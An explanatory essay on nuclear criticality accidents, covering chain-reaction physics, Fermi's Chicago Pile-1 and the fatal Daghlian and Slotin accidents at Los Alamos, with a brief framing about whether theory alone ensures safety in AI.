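# Criticality accidents despite well-understood nuclear physics

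## How a chain reaction starts, and what was known about it by 1945

A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction in uranium or plutonium that people are handling, measuring or processing. It releases a burst of neutrons and gamma rays that can kill anyone nearby, usually without an explosion and often without damaging the equipment. The first happened in 1945 at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory in New Mexico. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), written by American and Russian specialists, describes 60 accidents up to the end of 1999, with 21 deaths. The review found that known physics could explain all 22 accidents in processing plants, and it attributed none of them to a faulty calculation by a criticality analyst, the person who works out how much material is safe in a given place.

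The accidents therefore show what can go wrong even when the theory of a hazard is right. This has some bearing on whether a theory of AI agency would be enough for safety. No one has such a theory, but it would predict what goals an AI system has and how it will pursue them in new conditions. Understanding the nuclear accidents requires a little physics.

### Fission and the multiplication factor

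Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are fissile, meaning they can sustain a chain reaction. When a neutron hits a nucleus of either, the nucleus can split. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and two or three more neutrons. Each new neutron may split another nucleus, be absorbed without causing fission, or escape through the surface of the material.

The multiplication factor, k, is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Below 1, the reaction dies away and the material is subcritical. At exactly 1, it holds steady and the material is critical. Above 1, it grows and the material is supercritical. A fission in uranium-235 metal yields about 2.6 neutrons on average. In a steady reaction, one of these causes the next fission and the other 1.6 are lost. Keeping the metal subcritical means ensuring that the average loss is always at least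 slightly more than 1.6.

### Delayed and prompt neutrons

How fast a supercritical reaction grows depends on when the neutrons appear. Nearly all of them, called prompt neutrons, come out within about a million-millionth of a second, as Kimpland, Grove and colleagues (2021) explain in *Critical Assemblies*. The rest, called delayed neutrons, come from fission fragments that decay later. The US Department of Energy's *Delayed Neutron Fractions for Various Fuels*, a table from a 1993 training handbook, lists six groups of these fragments, with half-lives between 0.23 and 55.6 seconds. Delayed neutrons make up 0.65% of all neutrons from uranium-235 and about 0.2% of those from plutonium-239.

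That small share creates a narrow band in which k is above 1 but the reaction still needs delayed neutrons to grow. The band runs from 1 to about 1.0065 for uranium-235 and from 1 to about 1.002 for plutonium-239. At the top of the band the material is prompt critical, meaning that prompt neutrons alone can keep the reaction going. Specialists call the step from critical to prompt critical a dollar, and a hundredth of that a cent. A dollar is less than a third as large for plutonium-239 as for uranium-235, so a small disturbance that leaves uranium within the band can push plutonium past the top of it.

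The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, teaches that the time in which power multiplies by e (about 2.7) equals the time per generation divided by k − 1. If a generation in a piece of metal lasts 10⁻⁸ seconds and the metal is 0.1% over prompt critical, power grows by a factor of e every 10⁻⁸ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ seconds. In a thousandth of a second, power would multiply by e a hundred times, growing by a factor of about 10⁴³, if nothing intervened. The burst is over long before a person can begin to move a hand, which takes about a fifth of a second.

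At 0.1% above critical, rather than 0.1% above prompt critical, the reaction can grow only with the help of delayed neutrons. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons Summary*, a page from the same handbook, gives their average delay as 12.5 seconds. Averaged over all the neutrons from uranium-235, of which 0.65% are delayed, this is 0.0065 × 12.5, or about 0.08 seconds per generation, and power takes about 80 seconds to grow by a factor of e. That gives an operator time to read a dial and push in a control rod. Reactors operate in this range, as did the first one, Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago, in 1942.

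In a fissile solution, water slows the neutrons, so each generation lasts about 10⁻⁴ seconds. At 0.1% above prompt critical, the number of neutrons grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every tenth of a second. This is ten thousand times slower than in metal, but still too fast for anyone to react.

### The properties that decide criticality

There is no single critical mass of uranium or plutonium. The figure depends on what else is mixed with the metal, what stands around it and what shape it has. A training guide for people who handle such material, Idaho National Laboratory's *Criticality Safety Basics for INL FMHs and CSOs* (2012), gives these values for spheres:

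| Material | Surroundings | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 metal | None | 46.8 kg |
| Uranium-235 metal | 30 cm of water | 22.8 kg |
| Uranium-235 metal | 19 cm of graphite | 13.5 kg |
| Uranium-235 in water, at the best mixture | Thick water | 0.80 kg |
| Plutonium-239 metal | Thick water | 5.2 kg |
| Plutonium-239 in water, at the best mixture | Thick water | 0.50 kg |

The first three rows show reflection. A reflector is any surrounding material that sends escaping neutrons back into the fissile material. Water, graphite, steel and concrete all reflect neutrons, and so does the human body, which is mostly water. So someone who leans over a vessel or picks it up raises k.

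Moderation accounts for the drop in critical mass from tens of kilograms to less than one. Slow neutrons are far more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and a moderator such as water slows neutrons through collisions. Dissolving plutonium in the right amount of water cuts the critical mass to about a tenth. Too much water raises it again, because hydrogen also absorbs neutrons. Below about 12 grams of uranium-235 per litre, no quantity of an evenly mixed solution can become critical. A low concentration therefore protects against criticality, but the concentration can rise if liquid evaporates or solids settle at the bottom of a tank.

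Enrichment is the percentage of uranium-235 in the uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1%, and no amount of it can sustain a chain reaction in ordinary water. The more enriched the uranium, the less of it is needed for a chain reaction. According to the guide, absorbers such as boron and cadmium capture neutrons, and two vessels that are each subcritical can become critical when they stand close together and exchange neutrons.

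Shape matters because neutrons are produced throughout the material but escape only through its surface. Fifty litres of solution in a column 12 centimetres across stand about 4.4 metres high and have a surface of roughly 16,900 square centimetres. In a tank 40 centimetres across, the same fifty litres stand 40 centimetres high and have a surface of about 7,500 square centimetres, so the neutrons have less than half as much surface to escape through. Adding liquid to the column hardly helps the reaction, because the side area per unit of volume is 2 divided by the radius, whatever the height, and a taller column therefore loses nearly the same proportion of its neutrons as a short one. In a wide tank, each extra litre makes the liquid's shape more compact until it is about as deep as it is wide.

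Engineers say a vessel has a favourable geometry if it is narrow or thin enough to keep its intended solution subcritical however full it is. A wide tank needs a mass limit instead, a rule on how much fissile material may go in, which works only if people know how much is already there. Liquid in a wide tank may also be subcritical only because it is shallow. McLaughlin and colleagues show that a layer a fifth as deep as it is wide needs about three and a half times as much uranium as a sphere to become critical. Tilting the tank, stirring the liquid or moving it to another vessel can remove that margin without adding any uranium.

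### How a burst ends

A supercritical assembly heats itself, and the heat works against the reaction. Metal expands, so neutrons escape more easily. Solutions also expand, and they fill with gas because the radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Los Alamos called its early solution-fuelled reactors "water boilers" because the escaping gas made them look like they were boiling, according to Kimpland and colleagues.

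In the simplest model, which McLaughlin and colleagues set out, k falls in proportion to the energy released so far. Power rises until k has fallen to prompt critical. About as much energy again is released as the power falls, so the material ends as far below prompt critical as it began above it. An assembly that starts at $1.20 comes out of its first spike at about $0.80, which is still above critical, so the power settles to a lower level instead of dropping to zero. For the metal in the example above, the spike lasts about 35 millionths of a second.

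Solutions often go on to produce further spikes. As the bubbles escape, the liquid becomes denser and k rises again. In French experiments that deliberately set off such excursions, the later spikes came every 10 to 20 seconds, each weaker than the first, until the power levelled off. The one-dollar threshold is also less distinct in a solution, where an excursion that peaks at $0.90 looks much like one that peaks at $1.10. Such an accident can continue for hours, until enough liquid has boiled off or splashed out or somebody intervenes. Most of the 22 plant accidents did not stop after one burst, which is why leaving the room at once has saved lives.

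The size of the first spike depends partly on chance, because a chain reaction needs a neutron to start it. If few stray neutrons are present, a solution that is still filling a tank can go well past prompt critical before a lasting chain begins, which makes the first spike larger.

### What it does to people

The burst releases a modest amount of energy. In the French experiments, the first spike usually produced about 10¹⁵ fissions per litre, enough to warm the liquid by about seven degrees. The burst did not damage equipment in any of the 22 plant accidents; the harm comes from the radiation. Based on the dose rates measured in those experiments, a first spike in 40 litres of solution in a vessel 30 centimetres wide would give a person 4 metres away roughly 80 rad of gamma rays, and someone at arm's length far more.

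The rad is a unit of absorbed dose, the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of tissue. The modern unit, the gray, is one joule per kilogram and equals 100 rad. The rem is a unit of dose adjusted for the kind of radiation, because a rad of neutrons does more biological damage than a rad of gamma rays. For gamma rays, one rad is about one rem.

Survival becomes uncertain at a whole-body dose of around 400 rem. In 1958 six people at a research reactor in Vinca, Yugoslavia, received estimated doses between 205 and 433 rem. One died, and the other five recovered after severe radiation sickness. Four workers at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, received estimated doses of 3,000 rad or more in accidents in 1957 and 1958, and died within twelve days. Investigators reconstruct accident doses, often from blood samples, and a single figure can leave out large differences between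 parts of the body.

### Theory and measurement in 1945

Physicists had worked out most of this theory before the first death. Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, traces the early estimates of the critical mass of a bare uranium-235 sphere, which modern calculation puts at 46 kilograms. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated 0.6 kilograms in 1940. A British government committee put it at 9 to 43 kilograms in 1941. By the spring of 1943 Los Alamos was using a figure of about 60 kilograms.

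The swings came from the numbers that went into the formula more than from the formula itself. Frisch and Peierls had assumed that a uranium nucleus presents to a fast neutron a target for fission about eight times its real size. The version of the formula in use at Los Alamos from 1943 gives the critical radius r as:

r = f × (π/√3) × √(L₁ × L₂ / (ν − 1))

Here L₁ is the average distance a neutron travels before it causes a fission, L₂ is roughly the distance it travels before a collision deflects it, ν is the number of neutrons per fission, and f is a correction for small spheres. The material has to be large compared with both distances or the neutrons escape too soon, but it can be smaller if each fission yields more neutrons. With modern values, the formula overstates the radius by only 6%, or the mass by about 20%. Chadwick finds that the uncertainties in the underlying data were often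 25 to 50% when the project began and had in many cases fallen below 5 to 10% by 1945. He also notes that some early estimates were nearly right because their errors cancelled.

Los Alamos had also tested prompt criticality. In early 1945 Frisch's group dropped a slug of uranium hydride through a hole in a slightly subcritical block of the same material, making the combined mass prompt critical for a few thousandths of a second. Richard Feynman compared the plan to tickling a sleeping dragon's tail, which gave the machine its name, the Dragon. Frisch later recalled that the bursts agreed very well with theory. Two people who worked on it, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died in criticality accidents at the same laboratory within about sixteen months.

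By 1945 physicists had much more theory than measurements of critical mass. In 1943 Robert Serber told new arrivals at Los Alamos in his lectures that critical masses would "have to be determined by actual test". *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) describes those tests. Enough material for them began to arrive only in late 1944, and nobody built a critical sphere of bare uranium metal until 1951, or of bare plutonium until 1954. The wartime rule for how critical mass varies with density used an exponent of −1.4, but the correct exponent is −2. Hutchinson and colleagues say nobody could then accurately estimate criticality for an irregularly shaped object surrounded by several materials. Physicists knew which way each property pushed k, and how fast power would grow past prompt critical, but they often could not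 say exactly how many more bricks would make a particular stack critical.

Processing plants had a similar problem with tanks. In 1957, Mayak was still calculating estimates of safe dimensions and concentrations because Russia had no directly applicable measurements. It set up its own experiments only after a fatal accident in April of that year. Compilations of critical-mass data began to appear in the late 1950s, including an American *Nuclear Safety Guide* in 1957, and national standards came later. Missing data alone cannot explain the accidents, since McLaughlin and colleagues trace none of those at plants to an analyst's miscalculation. But staff at a plant like Mayak could only estimate roughly how close a given tank was to criticality.

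### Plants and experiments

The 60 accidents fall into two groups that need different explanations. Process accidents happened in plants that were never meant to come near criticality. The operators were usually not experts in the physics, and they worked within arm's reach of the vessels with only equipment and rules to keep the material subcritical. The 22 process accidents killed nine people, and all but one involved solutions or slurries.

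The other 38 happened in critical experiments or research reactors, where people deliberately bring material to or near criticality. The staff were usually experts, and after 1946 they increasingly worked behind shielding or at a distance. These accidents killed twelve people. An accident can be hard to classify. McLaughlin and colleagues count one at Mayak in January 1958 as a process accident, although the vessel belonged to a critical experiment, because the measurements were over and the team was emptying it.

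## Chicago Pile-1, 1942: an experiment that went as predicted

Chicago Pile-1 was the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built it in late 1942 in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field, using about 385 tons of graphite and 46 tons of uranium, most of it as oxide. On 2 December they made it critical, let the power climb to about half a watt and shut it down. The pile had no radiation shielding and no cooling. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody understands AI well enough to build a superhuman one safely, cite the experiment as a case where understanding prevented a disaster.

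### Estimating the critical size

The team first had to find k for a lattice of uranium lumps set in graphite. Fermi invented a test that needed only a small pile. Physicists put a neutron source near the base of a square column of the lattice and measured how quickly the neutron count fell with height. Leakage through the sides makes the count fall at a rate that depends on the column's width. If the count falls more slowly than that, the lattice is producing more neutrons than it absorbs. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, his declassified report on the pile, includes the calculation:

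k = 1 + L² × (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

Here a is the effective width of the column, b is the height over which the count falls by a factor of e, and L measures how far a neutron typically gets before the lattice absorbs it. One oxide lattice had a = 256.9 cm, b = 62.74 cm and L² = 712 cm², which gives k = 1.032. This value is for an infinite lattice. Neutrons leak out of a real pile, so it has to be large enough for the excess of k over 1 to cover the loss.

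Herbert Anderson, one of the two physicists in charge of building the Chicago pile, reports in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974) that the first such column, at Columbia University in 1941, gave only 0.87. With purer materials, later columns reached 1.039 for uranium oxide and 1.07 for uranium metal. The team built thirty of these smaller piles before the full-sized one.

The tests slightly underestimated k for the lattice. Fermi later concluded that the true values were probably 0.003 or 0.004 higher, a difference about half the width of the band between critical and prompt critical. The error was in the dangerous direction, since the pile became critical at a smaller size than planned. The team caught this because they kept measuring as they built.

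### Measuring layer by layer

Each night the builders left an indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and a pile multiplies them more as it nears criticality. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's activity to get a number that would reach zero at the critical size.

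| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius² ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 33 | 345 | 178 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | Rises without limit | – |

A straight line through the figures for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero just before layer 56. This forecast of the critical size hardly depends on the earlier estimates of k, so the team would have had warning even if those estimates had been badly wrong. The original design had about 75 layers, but the team stopped at layer 57, about one layer past the critical size.

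Well before that point they had slid neutron-absorbing strips of cadmium into slots in the graphite. A single strip was enough to keep the pile subcritical. Anderson recalls that they padlocked the strips and took them out only to measure, and that only he and Walter Zinn, who ran the other shift, had keys. Anderson's crew finished layer 57 on the night of 1 December. He could tell from the neutron count that removing the last strip would start the reaction, but Fermi had made him promise to record the measurement, lock everything and go to bed.

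### The approach to criticality

The next day the physicist George Weil pulled out the last control rod in steps, mostly of six inches or a foot. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, as it does in any subcritical pile. Fermi compared the new level with his prediction and used the result to improve his next prediction. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), which draws on interviews with the participants, describes him pointing to the spot on the chart where the pen would stop.

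Shortly before noon an automatic rod dropped into the pile because the team had set its trip point too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. In mid-afternoon he asked Weil to pull the control rod out another foot. He told Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago project, that this time the trace would "climb and continue to climb", and it did. In the usual account, Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes and then ordered the emergency rod in, but he wrote in his own report that the automatic safety device ended the run.

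Yudkowsky and Soares write that the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes and rose about 16,000-fold. Fourteen doublings do give a factor of 16,384, but the two-minute doubling time is doubtful. Fermi reports that with all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly every minute, with a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. A relaxation time is the time for growth by a factor of e, not 2. With an average generation of about 0.08 seconds, the relaxation time is 0.08 ÷ 0.0006, or about 130 seconds, which fits Fermi's two minutes.

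At that rate, the intensity would have grown several hundred thousand times in 28 minutes. The final power was too low for that. By Fermi's conversion, half a watt corresponds to about 2.2 million counts per minute at the centre, less than 200 times the 12,400 that the foil had already shown at layer 54. Weil's rod was probably still partly inside the pile, which would have slowed the growth. The true rise during the run was probably well below 16,000-fold, and the growth was still slow, exponential and expected.

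### Yudkowsky and Soares's reading

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), notes that the pile, which stood in the middle of a large city, had no inspectors, operating rules, impact statements or containment building. They argue that disaster was avoided "by understanding, not by safety theater", because Fermi knew in advance that he was dealing with an exponential process, knew about delayed neutrons and knew where to stop. Inspectors watching the stacking would not have made it safer if they did not understand the bricks.

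Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that Fermi was being completely responsible, and they say he could have been wrong. He avoided many of the complications of an industrial reactor by running the pile at very low power. If some unknown effect had raised k as the intensity grew, they write, America would now have a Chicago Exclusion Zone. They think the wartime stakes may have justified the risk, partly because the experiment could not have destroyed humanity.

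Their example of such a surprise is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that released about three times the expected energy. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6, which produces the fusion fuel tritium when a neutron hits it, and treated lithium-7 as inert. But very fast neutrons also split lithium-7, which yields tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. The designers' careful work gave the wrong answer because their theory left out this reaction, not because an operator made a mistake or a safeguard failed. None of the plant accidents resulted from a gap in the theory like this one.

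The people in charge in 1942 had a similar worry. Compton later wrote that his only doubt came from the chance of an unforeseen development at energies far beyond anyone's experience. He could not see how the pile could explode like a bomb, but he thought it might release dangerous radiation. He did not ask the university's president for permission because he thought the president would have had to refuse. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had "serious misgivings" about the site but did not interfere, according to a passage from his memoir in the Isegoria blog post *He was invited by Compton* (2025). The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* quotes the Atomic Energy Commission's official historians, who called the test a "gamble" and a "possibly catastrophic experiment".

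Fermi's knowledge did have gaps. He did not yet know the pile's temperature coefficient, the amount by which k changes as a pile warms up. A runaway reaction slows itself if k falls with heat and speeds up if k rises. Anderson calls this a long unanswered problem, and the team found the answer only after the pile was running, by opening a window to let in cold air. At half a watt the pile barely warmed, so the answer did not matter on 2 December. Two years later, the first large plutonium-producing reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, lost power soon after starting because xenon, one of its fission products, was absorbing neutrons. This effect of high power was unforeseen, but it happened to lower k.

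### The safeguards

The pile lacked bureaucratic safety measures but had plenty of physical ones. An appendix to Fermi's report describes two safety rods that weights would pull into the pile if a catch released them. Three circuits, each with its own neutron detector, could trip the catches, and the rods took about two seconds to go in. A loss of current also released a rod, so a power failure would have shut the pile down. Zinn had built another weighted rod, called Zip, which hung from a rope. Anderson remembers Zinn holding the rope. In other accounts, Zinn tied it to the balcony rail, and the physicist Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut it. Three more men waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it if the rods failed.

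Hilberry, at least, thought some of this was for show. He "felt silly as hell" holding the axe, according to Argonne National Laboratory, the successor to the Chicago project. But the engineers who built the control system wrote that they had made it elaborate because of their "initial lack of knowledge" about how the pile would behave.

These safeguards did not depend on Fermi's estimate of the critical size, since a detector that trips at a set intensity works just as well if the pile becomes critical ten layers early. They relied on delayed neutrons, however, to keep the growth in power slow. A neutron generation in graphite lasts about a thousandth of a second. If the pile had somehow gone 1% past prompt critical, power would have grown by a factor of e every tenth of a second. That is nearly 500-million-fold in the two seconds that the rods needed, and a man with an axe or a bucket would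 have taken longer than the rods.

The best protection against prompt criticality was the size of the pile. The team stopped stacking when k, with all the cadmium removed, was 1.0006. That was less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical, so nobody could have made the pile prompt critical by pulling rods. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore mistaken when they write that Fermi, having reached 1.0006, chose not to have the control rod pulled out further. The correction helps their case in one respect, since someone had to know why to stop at layer 57. But the builders knew from their daily measurements that they had reached that point, while theory and the small test piles had led them to plan for a larger pile.

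### Does a reactor explode at 0.65%?

Yudkowsky and Soares also write that a reactor explodes if it goes 0.65% past the point where it starts to work. The number is right for prompt criticality in uranium-235, but what happens beyond that point depends on the system. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a wartime Los Alamos report, calls any chain reaction that prompt neutrons can sustain alone "explosive", because the neutron population doubles in a small fraction of a second. The claim is correct in that sense, but a reactor that passes this point often does not explode in the ordinary sense.

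Neither Frisch's Dragon nor the French solution experiments blew up when they went past prompt critical. Operators of TRIGA research reactors go past prompt critical on purpose, since k drops as soon as the fuel heats up. Water-cooled power reactors can behave far more violently. In January 1961, someone at SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho, pulled a control rod too far by hand. The reactor went prompt critical, the water flashed to steam, and the blast killed all three men there. The same kind of surge probably began the destruction of the Chernobyl reactor in 1986.

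Past 0.65%, the outcome depends on how much further k rises, how quickly heat brings it down again, and whether anything nearby, such as water, can burst the container. Chicago Pile-1 had no water. Yudkowsky and Soares's other description of a runaway pile, in which the graphite catches fire or the uranium melts, is closer to what Compton feared. Either way, the radiation could have killed the people in the squash court.

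### Who knew what

In *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (1993), Albert Wattenberg, who helped build the pile, called it a "quantitative experiment" in which Fermi chose every cautious step and every measurement. Anderson and Zinn, who had measured k in the test piles, directed the stacking, took the daily readings and held the keys. They met Fermi every day to report how many layers they had finished and agree on what to add next. When the count rose faster than the design implied, they knew what it meant and had the authority to stop building. Fermi, the theorist, stood at the instruments and gave the orders on 2 December.

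The team also had time, because the pile changed by a few layers a day and its power took a minute or more to double with the rods out. Louis Slotin, who worked on the monitoring and control equipment and was in the room that day, understood this as well as almost anyone. He later worked by hand with bare fissile metal at Los Alamos.

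## Los Alamos, 1945 and 1946: the deaths of Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin

Less than three years after the Chicago experiment, physicists at Los Alamos were placing reflectors around plutonium by hand to see how close it came to criticality. Harry Daghlian dropped a reflector brick on 21 August 1945, and Louis Slotin let a reflector shell slip on 21 May 1946. They were working with the same plutonium sphere, and each died of radiation sickness within a month of his accident.

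### The core and the experiments

The plutonium core was a sphere about nine centimetres across, weighing 6.2 kilograms and made in two halves with a thin nickel coating. It was the third plutonium bomb core ever made, after those that exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico and over Nagasaki. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The Third Core's Revenge*, dates its casting to about 13 August 1945, when the army still thought it might drop another plutonium bomb. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, and the core stayed at Los Alamos.

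The sphere was subcritical on its own. In a bomb, a reflector called a tamper surrounds the core, and the designers wanted to know how close different tampers brought the core to criticality. An experimenter put a small neutron source near the core, added pieces of reflector one at a time and watched the neutron count rise, much as Fermi's team had done while building the pile.

The physicists knew these experiments were dangerous. *What Has Happened to the Survivors* (Hempelmann, Lushbaugh and Voelz, 1979), a medical follow-up of the two accidents, explains that they worked by hand because they had no remote-control mechanism they trusted. They feared that a mechanism could fail and cause a small nuclear explosion, which they believed a meticulous operator could avoid. Hundreds of these experiments had gone well.

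Two unplanned bursts had already occurred at the laboratory that year. On 11 February the Dragon machine, which normally produced about 10¹¹ fissions at a time, produced 6 × 10¹⁵, and its uranium blistered and swelled. On 6 June water leaked into a plastic box holding 35 kilograms of uranium inside a tank, and the uranium became supercritical before the tank was full. That burst was larger than either of the fatal ones, but nobody received a lethal dose. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, nobody at the time regarded either event as a criticality accident, and the experimenters were using the uranium from the tank again three days later.

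### Daghlian, 21 August 1945

Daghlian was 24 and had not yet finished his doctorate. He belonged to Otto Frisch's group and had helped take the first core to the Trinity site, according to the National Park Service. Two experiments with tungsten carbide bricks went well on 21 August, and a third was planned for the next morning. Daghlian started it at 9.55 that night instead. The only other person in the laboratory was a military guard, who sat three or four metres away with his back to the experiment, reading a newspaper.

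Daghlian built four layers of 4.4-kilogram bricks around the sphere. He was holding another brick over the middle of the fifth layer when the neutron counters showed that it would make the assembly supercritical. As he drew it back, it slipped from his left hand and fell onto the centre of the stack. He pushed it off with his right hand, saw a blue glow and began to take the bricks apart. The glow, which came from air ionised by the radiation, lit up the guard's newspaper.

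The counters had given a correct warning, and Daghlian had understood it. He dropped the brick while acting on it.

In October the laboratory repeated the experiment to work out his dose. This time the assembly reached only about 60 cents, well short of prompt critical, but it still produced about 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions. An assembly can therefore release as much energy as a fatal burst without becoming prompt critical, although the release takes longer and gives people some time to act.

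### Slotin, 21 May 1946

Slotin had assembled the core for the Trinity test and had led the critical assemblies group since late 1945. In May 1946 he was about to leave for Bikini Atoll, where the United States was preparing Operation Crossroads, its first postwar nuclear tests. The fullest eyewitness account of his accident is a memo that the physicist Raemer Schreiber wrote a week later. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints it.

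Schreiber and a colleague were at the Pajarito Laboratory, in a canyon near Los Alamos, to check components for the tests. Alvin Graves, who was taking over Slotin's work, asked Slotin to demonstrate a critical assembly. Slotin replied that he did not have the right materials, but then remembered that the plutonium cores for Crossroads were there. He offered to do one "in about two minutes" with a beryllium reflector. Schreiber joked that he would leave if Slotin took two minutes but stay if he took half an hour. He wrote that he did not mean it seriously, because they all had confidence in Slotin's judgment.

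The core sat in a beryllium hemisphere 33 centimetres across, and a smaller hemisphere, 23 centimetres across, went on top. Hempelmann and colleagues write that Slotin first rested the upper hemisphere on aluminium spacers an inch thick. He then held it with his left thumb in a hole at the top and took the spacers out. He let one edge touch the lower hemisphere and propped up the opposite edge with a screwdriver. He was easing the screwdriver out when it slipped and the shell closed.

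Other accounts differ on the spacers. Schreiber wrote that Slotin had provided wedges to catch the shell if it dropped, and that they failed. In a narrative in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, which relies on the security guard Patrick Cleary, the screwdriver slipped while Slotin was removing a spacer, the lower hemisphere tilted, and all the spacers fell out. Schreiber was doing his own work and only glanced over occasionally, and Cleary knew little about the experiment, so neither account is conclusive. Whether Slotin removed the spacers on purpose affects how reckless he looks, but in all three accounts nothing held the shell up once it started to fall.

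Two or three minutes after Slotin started, Schreiber turned round at a noise or sudden movement. He saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat, and in the same instant Slotin flipped the upper shell off. Eight people were present. Malenfant's summary places the guard, Cleary, outside the room, but Schreiber lists him among those around the table.

The physicist Philip Morrison described Slotin's illness in a letter to a friend. For the first few days Slotin had painful hands and some nausea but was fairly cheerful. Then his stomach and intestines stopped working, he developed a high fever, and his white blood cells almost disappeared. The hospital had mistakenly given him Daghlian's old room, and he died in the same bed.

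### Fissions and doses

| | Daghlian | Slotin |
|---|---|---|
| Reflector | Tungsten carbide, 236 kg with the last brick | Beryllium |
| Fissions | About 10¹⁶ | About 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Dose according to McLaughlin and colleagues | 510 rem | About 2,100 rem |
| Dose according to Hempelmann and colleagues | 200 rad of neutrons, 110 of gamma rays | 1,000 rad of neutrons, 114 of gamma rays |
| Time from accident to death | 25 days | 9 days |

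The two sets of doses agree if a rad of neutrons counts as two rem. Daghlian's total is then 2 × 200 + 110, or 510 rem, and Slotin's is 2,114 rem. A 1948 estimate gave Slotin only 386 rad of neutrons, but physicists raised it in the 1960s after measuring the energies of the neutrons that leave such assemblies. Nobody in the room wore a film badge, so investigators worked out the neutron doses from the radioactive sodium in the victims' blood.

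Daghlian died on 15 September, 25 days after his accident, although McLaughlin and colleagues give 28 days and Hempelmann and colleagues give 24. He thought he had stayed near the assembly for at least ten minutes. Fission products keep emitting gamma rays after a reaction stops, and Hempelmann and colleagues say he received a substantial dose from this radiation. Taking the stack apart therefore probably added to his exposure.

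Published dose estimates differ most for Daghlian's guard. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate about 50 rem, while Hempelmann and colleagues give 8 rad of neutrons and almost no gamma rays, which would be about 16 rem. The seven others in the room with Slotin received between 37 and 360 rem, and Graves received the most. By 1979 Hempelmann and colleagues had followed six of the eight survivors of the two accidents for at least ten years. Two had died of acute leukaemia, including the guard, and radiation seemed a likely cause. Hempelmann and colleagues warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few people, and the guard's brother had also died of leukaemia.

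### Why a small slip was enough

In plutonium, the step from critical to prompt critical is only about 0.002 in k. Each fission yields about three neutrons, so an assembly that is just critical becomes prompt critical if a reflector makes about seven more neutrons in every ten thousand cause a fission. A brick on the middle of the stack could do that, and so could a beryllium shell that dropped a fraction of an inch. Malenfant writes that reflection from Slotin's hands and body affected his assembly so much that nobody could have reproduced it exactly.

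Slotin had probably received most of his dose before he could begin to move his hand. A person needs about 0.2 seconds to react, while a shell in free fall closes a gap of one centimetre in about 0.045 seconds. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that Slotin's assembly exceeded prompt critical by about 10 cents, or 0.0002 in k. If a generation lasts 10⁻⁸ seconds, power then grows by a factor of e every 50 millionths of a second. After thirty such steps, or 1.5 thousandths of a second, it has grown by a factor of about 10¹³. By then, or soon after, the heat had expanded the plutonium enough to end the burst.

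Throwing off the shell still helped. In the simple model of a burst, the first spike would have left the assembly at about $0.90, still supercritical. Had the shell stayed on, the reaction would have continued at lower power and kept irradiating everyone in the room. A similar continued reaction may explain why Daghlian's assembly produced about three times as many fissions as Slotin's. McLaughlin and colleagues calculate that if Daghlian's assembly had an excess reactivity of no more than 15 cents, it must have stayed together for several seconds.

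Schreiber concluded that an automatic safety device would not have prevented the accident, because the neutron count rose too quickly for any device he had seen at Los Alamos. He wrote that remote control would have kept people away from the burst, but that without something to separate the parts quickly, as Slotin had done, the assembly "might well have become a real explosion".

### What the two men knew

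Daghlian and Slotin knew prompt criticality from their work on the Dragon. In a later talk in *Criticality Safety*, Malenfant describes them as experienced researchers who were fully aware of the consequences and were doing work they had done before. Slotin also wrote the report on Daghlian's accident with two others, dated five days after it, so he knew how a falling piece of reflector had given a colleague a fatal dose from this core. He probably also knew that closing the beryllium shell would make the core critical, since Hempelmann and colleagues say that earlier work had shown this for hemispheres of these sizes.

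The guards knew far less. *The blue flash* (Wellerstein, 2016) quotes Cleary, a guard, as saying, "I did not actually know what the material or sphere was". His instructions were to keep fissile material in sight, but he was not sure whether they applied during a critical assembly. When he saw the glow and heard someone yell, he ran for the hills.

### Rules and warnings

After Daghlian's death the laboratory banned people from doing hazardous experiments alone, the only new procedure Malenfant mentions. Experimenters still assembled reflectors by hand, and Slotin could start a demonstration without a written plan or anyone's approval.

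Slotin followed the new rule. Schreiber wrote that the existing rules had been "nominally complied with" because the monitors were running, enough observers were present, and they had agreed to the procedure by saying nothing. A companion might have stopped Daghlian from starting at night or called for help afterwards. But no companion could have caught the brick, and the observers around Slotin could do nothing during the burst, which irradiated them too. Schreiber thought that Slotin had worked too fast, that he should have rehearsed without plutonium, and that everyone not involved should have left the room.

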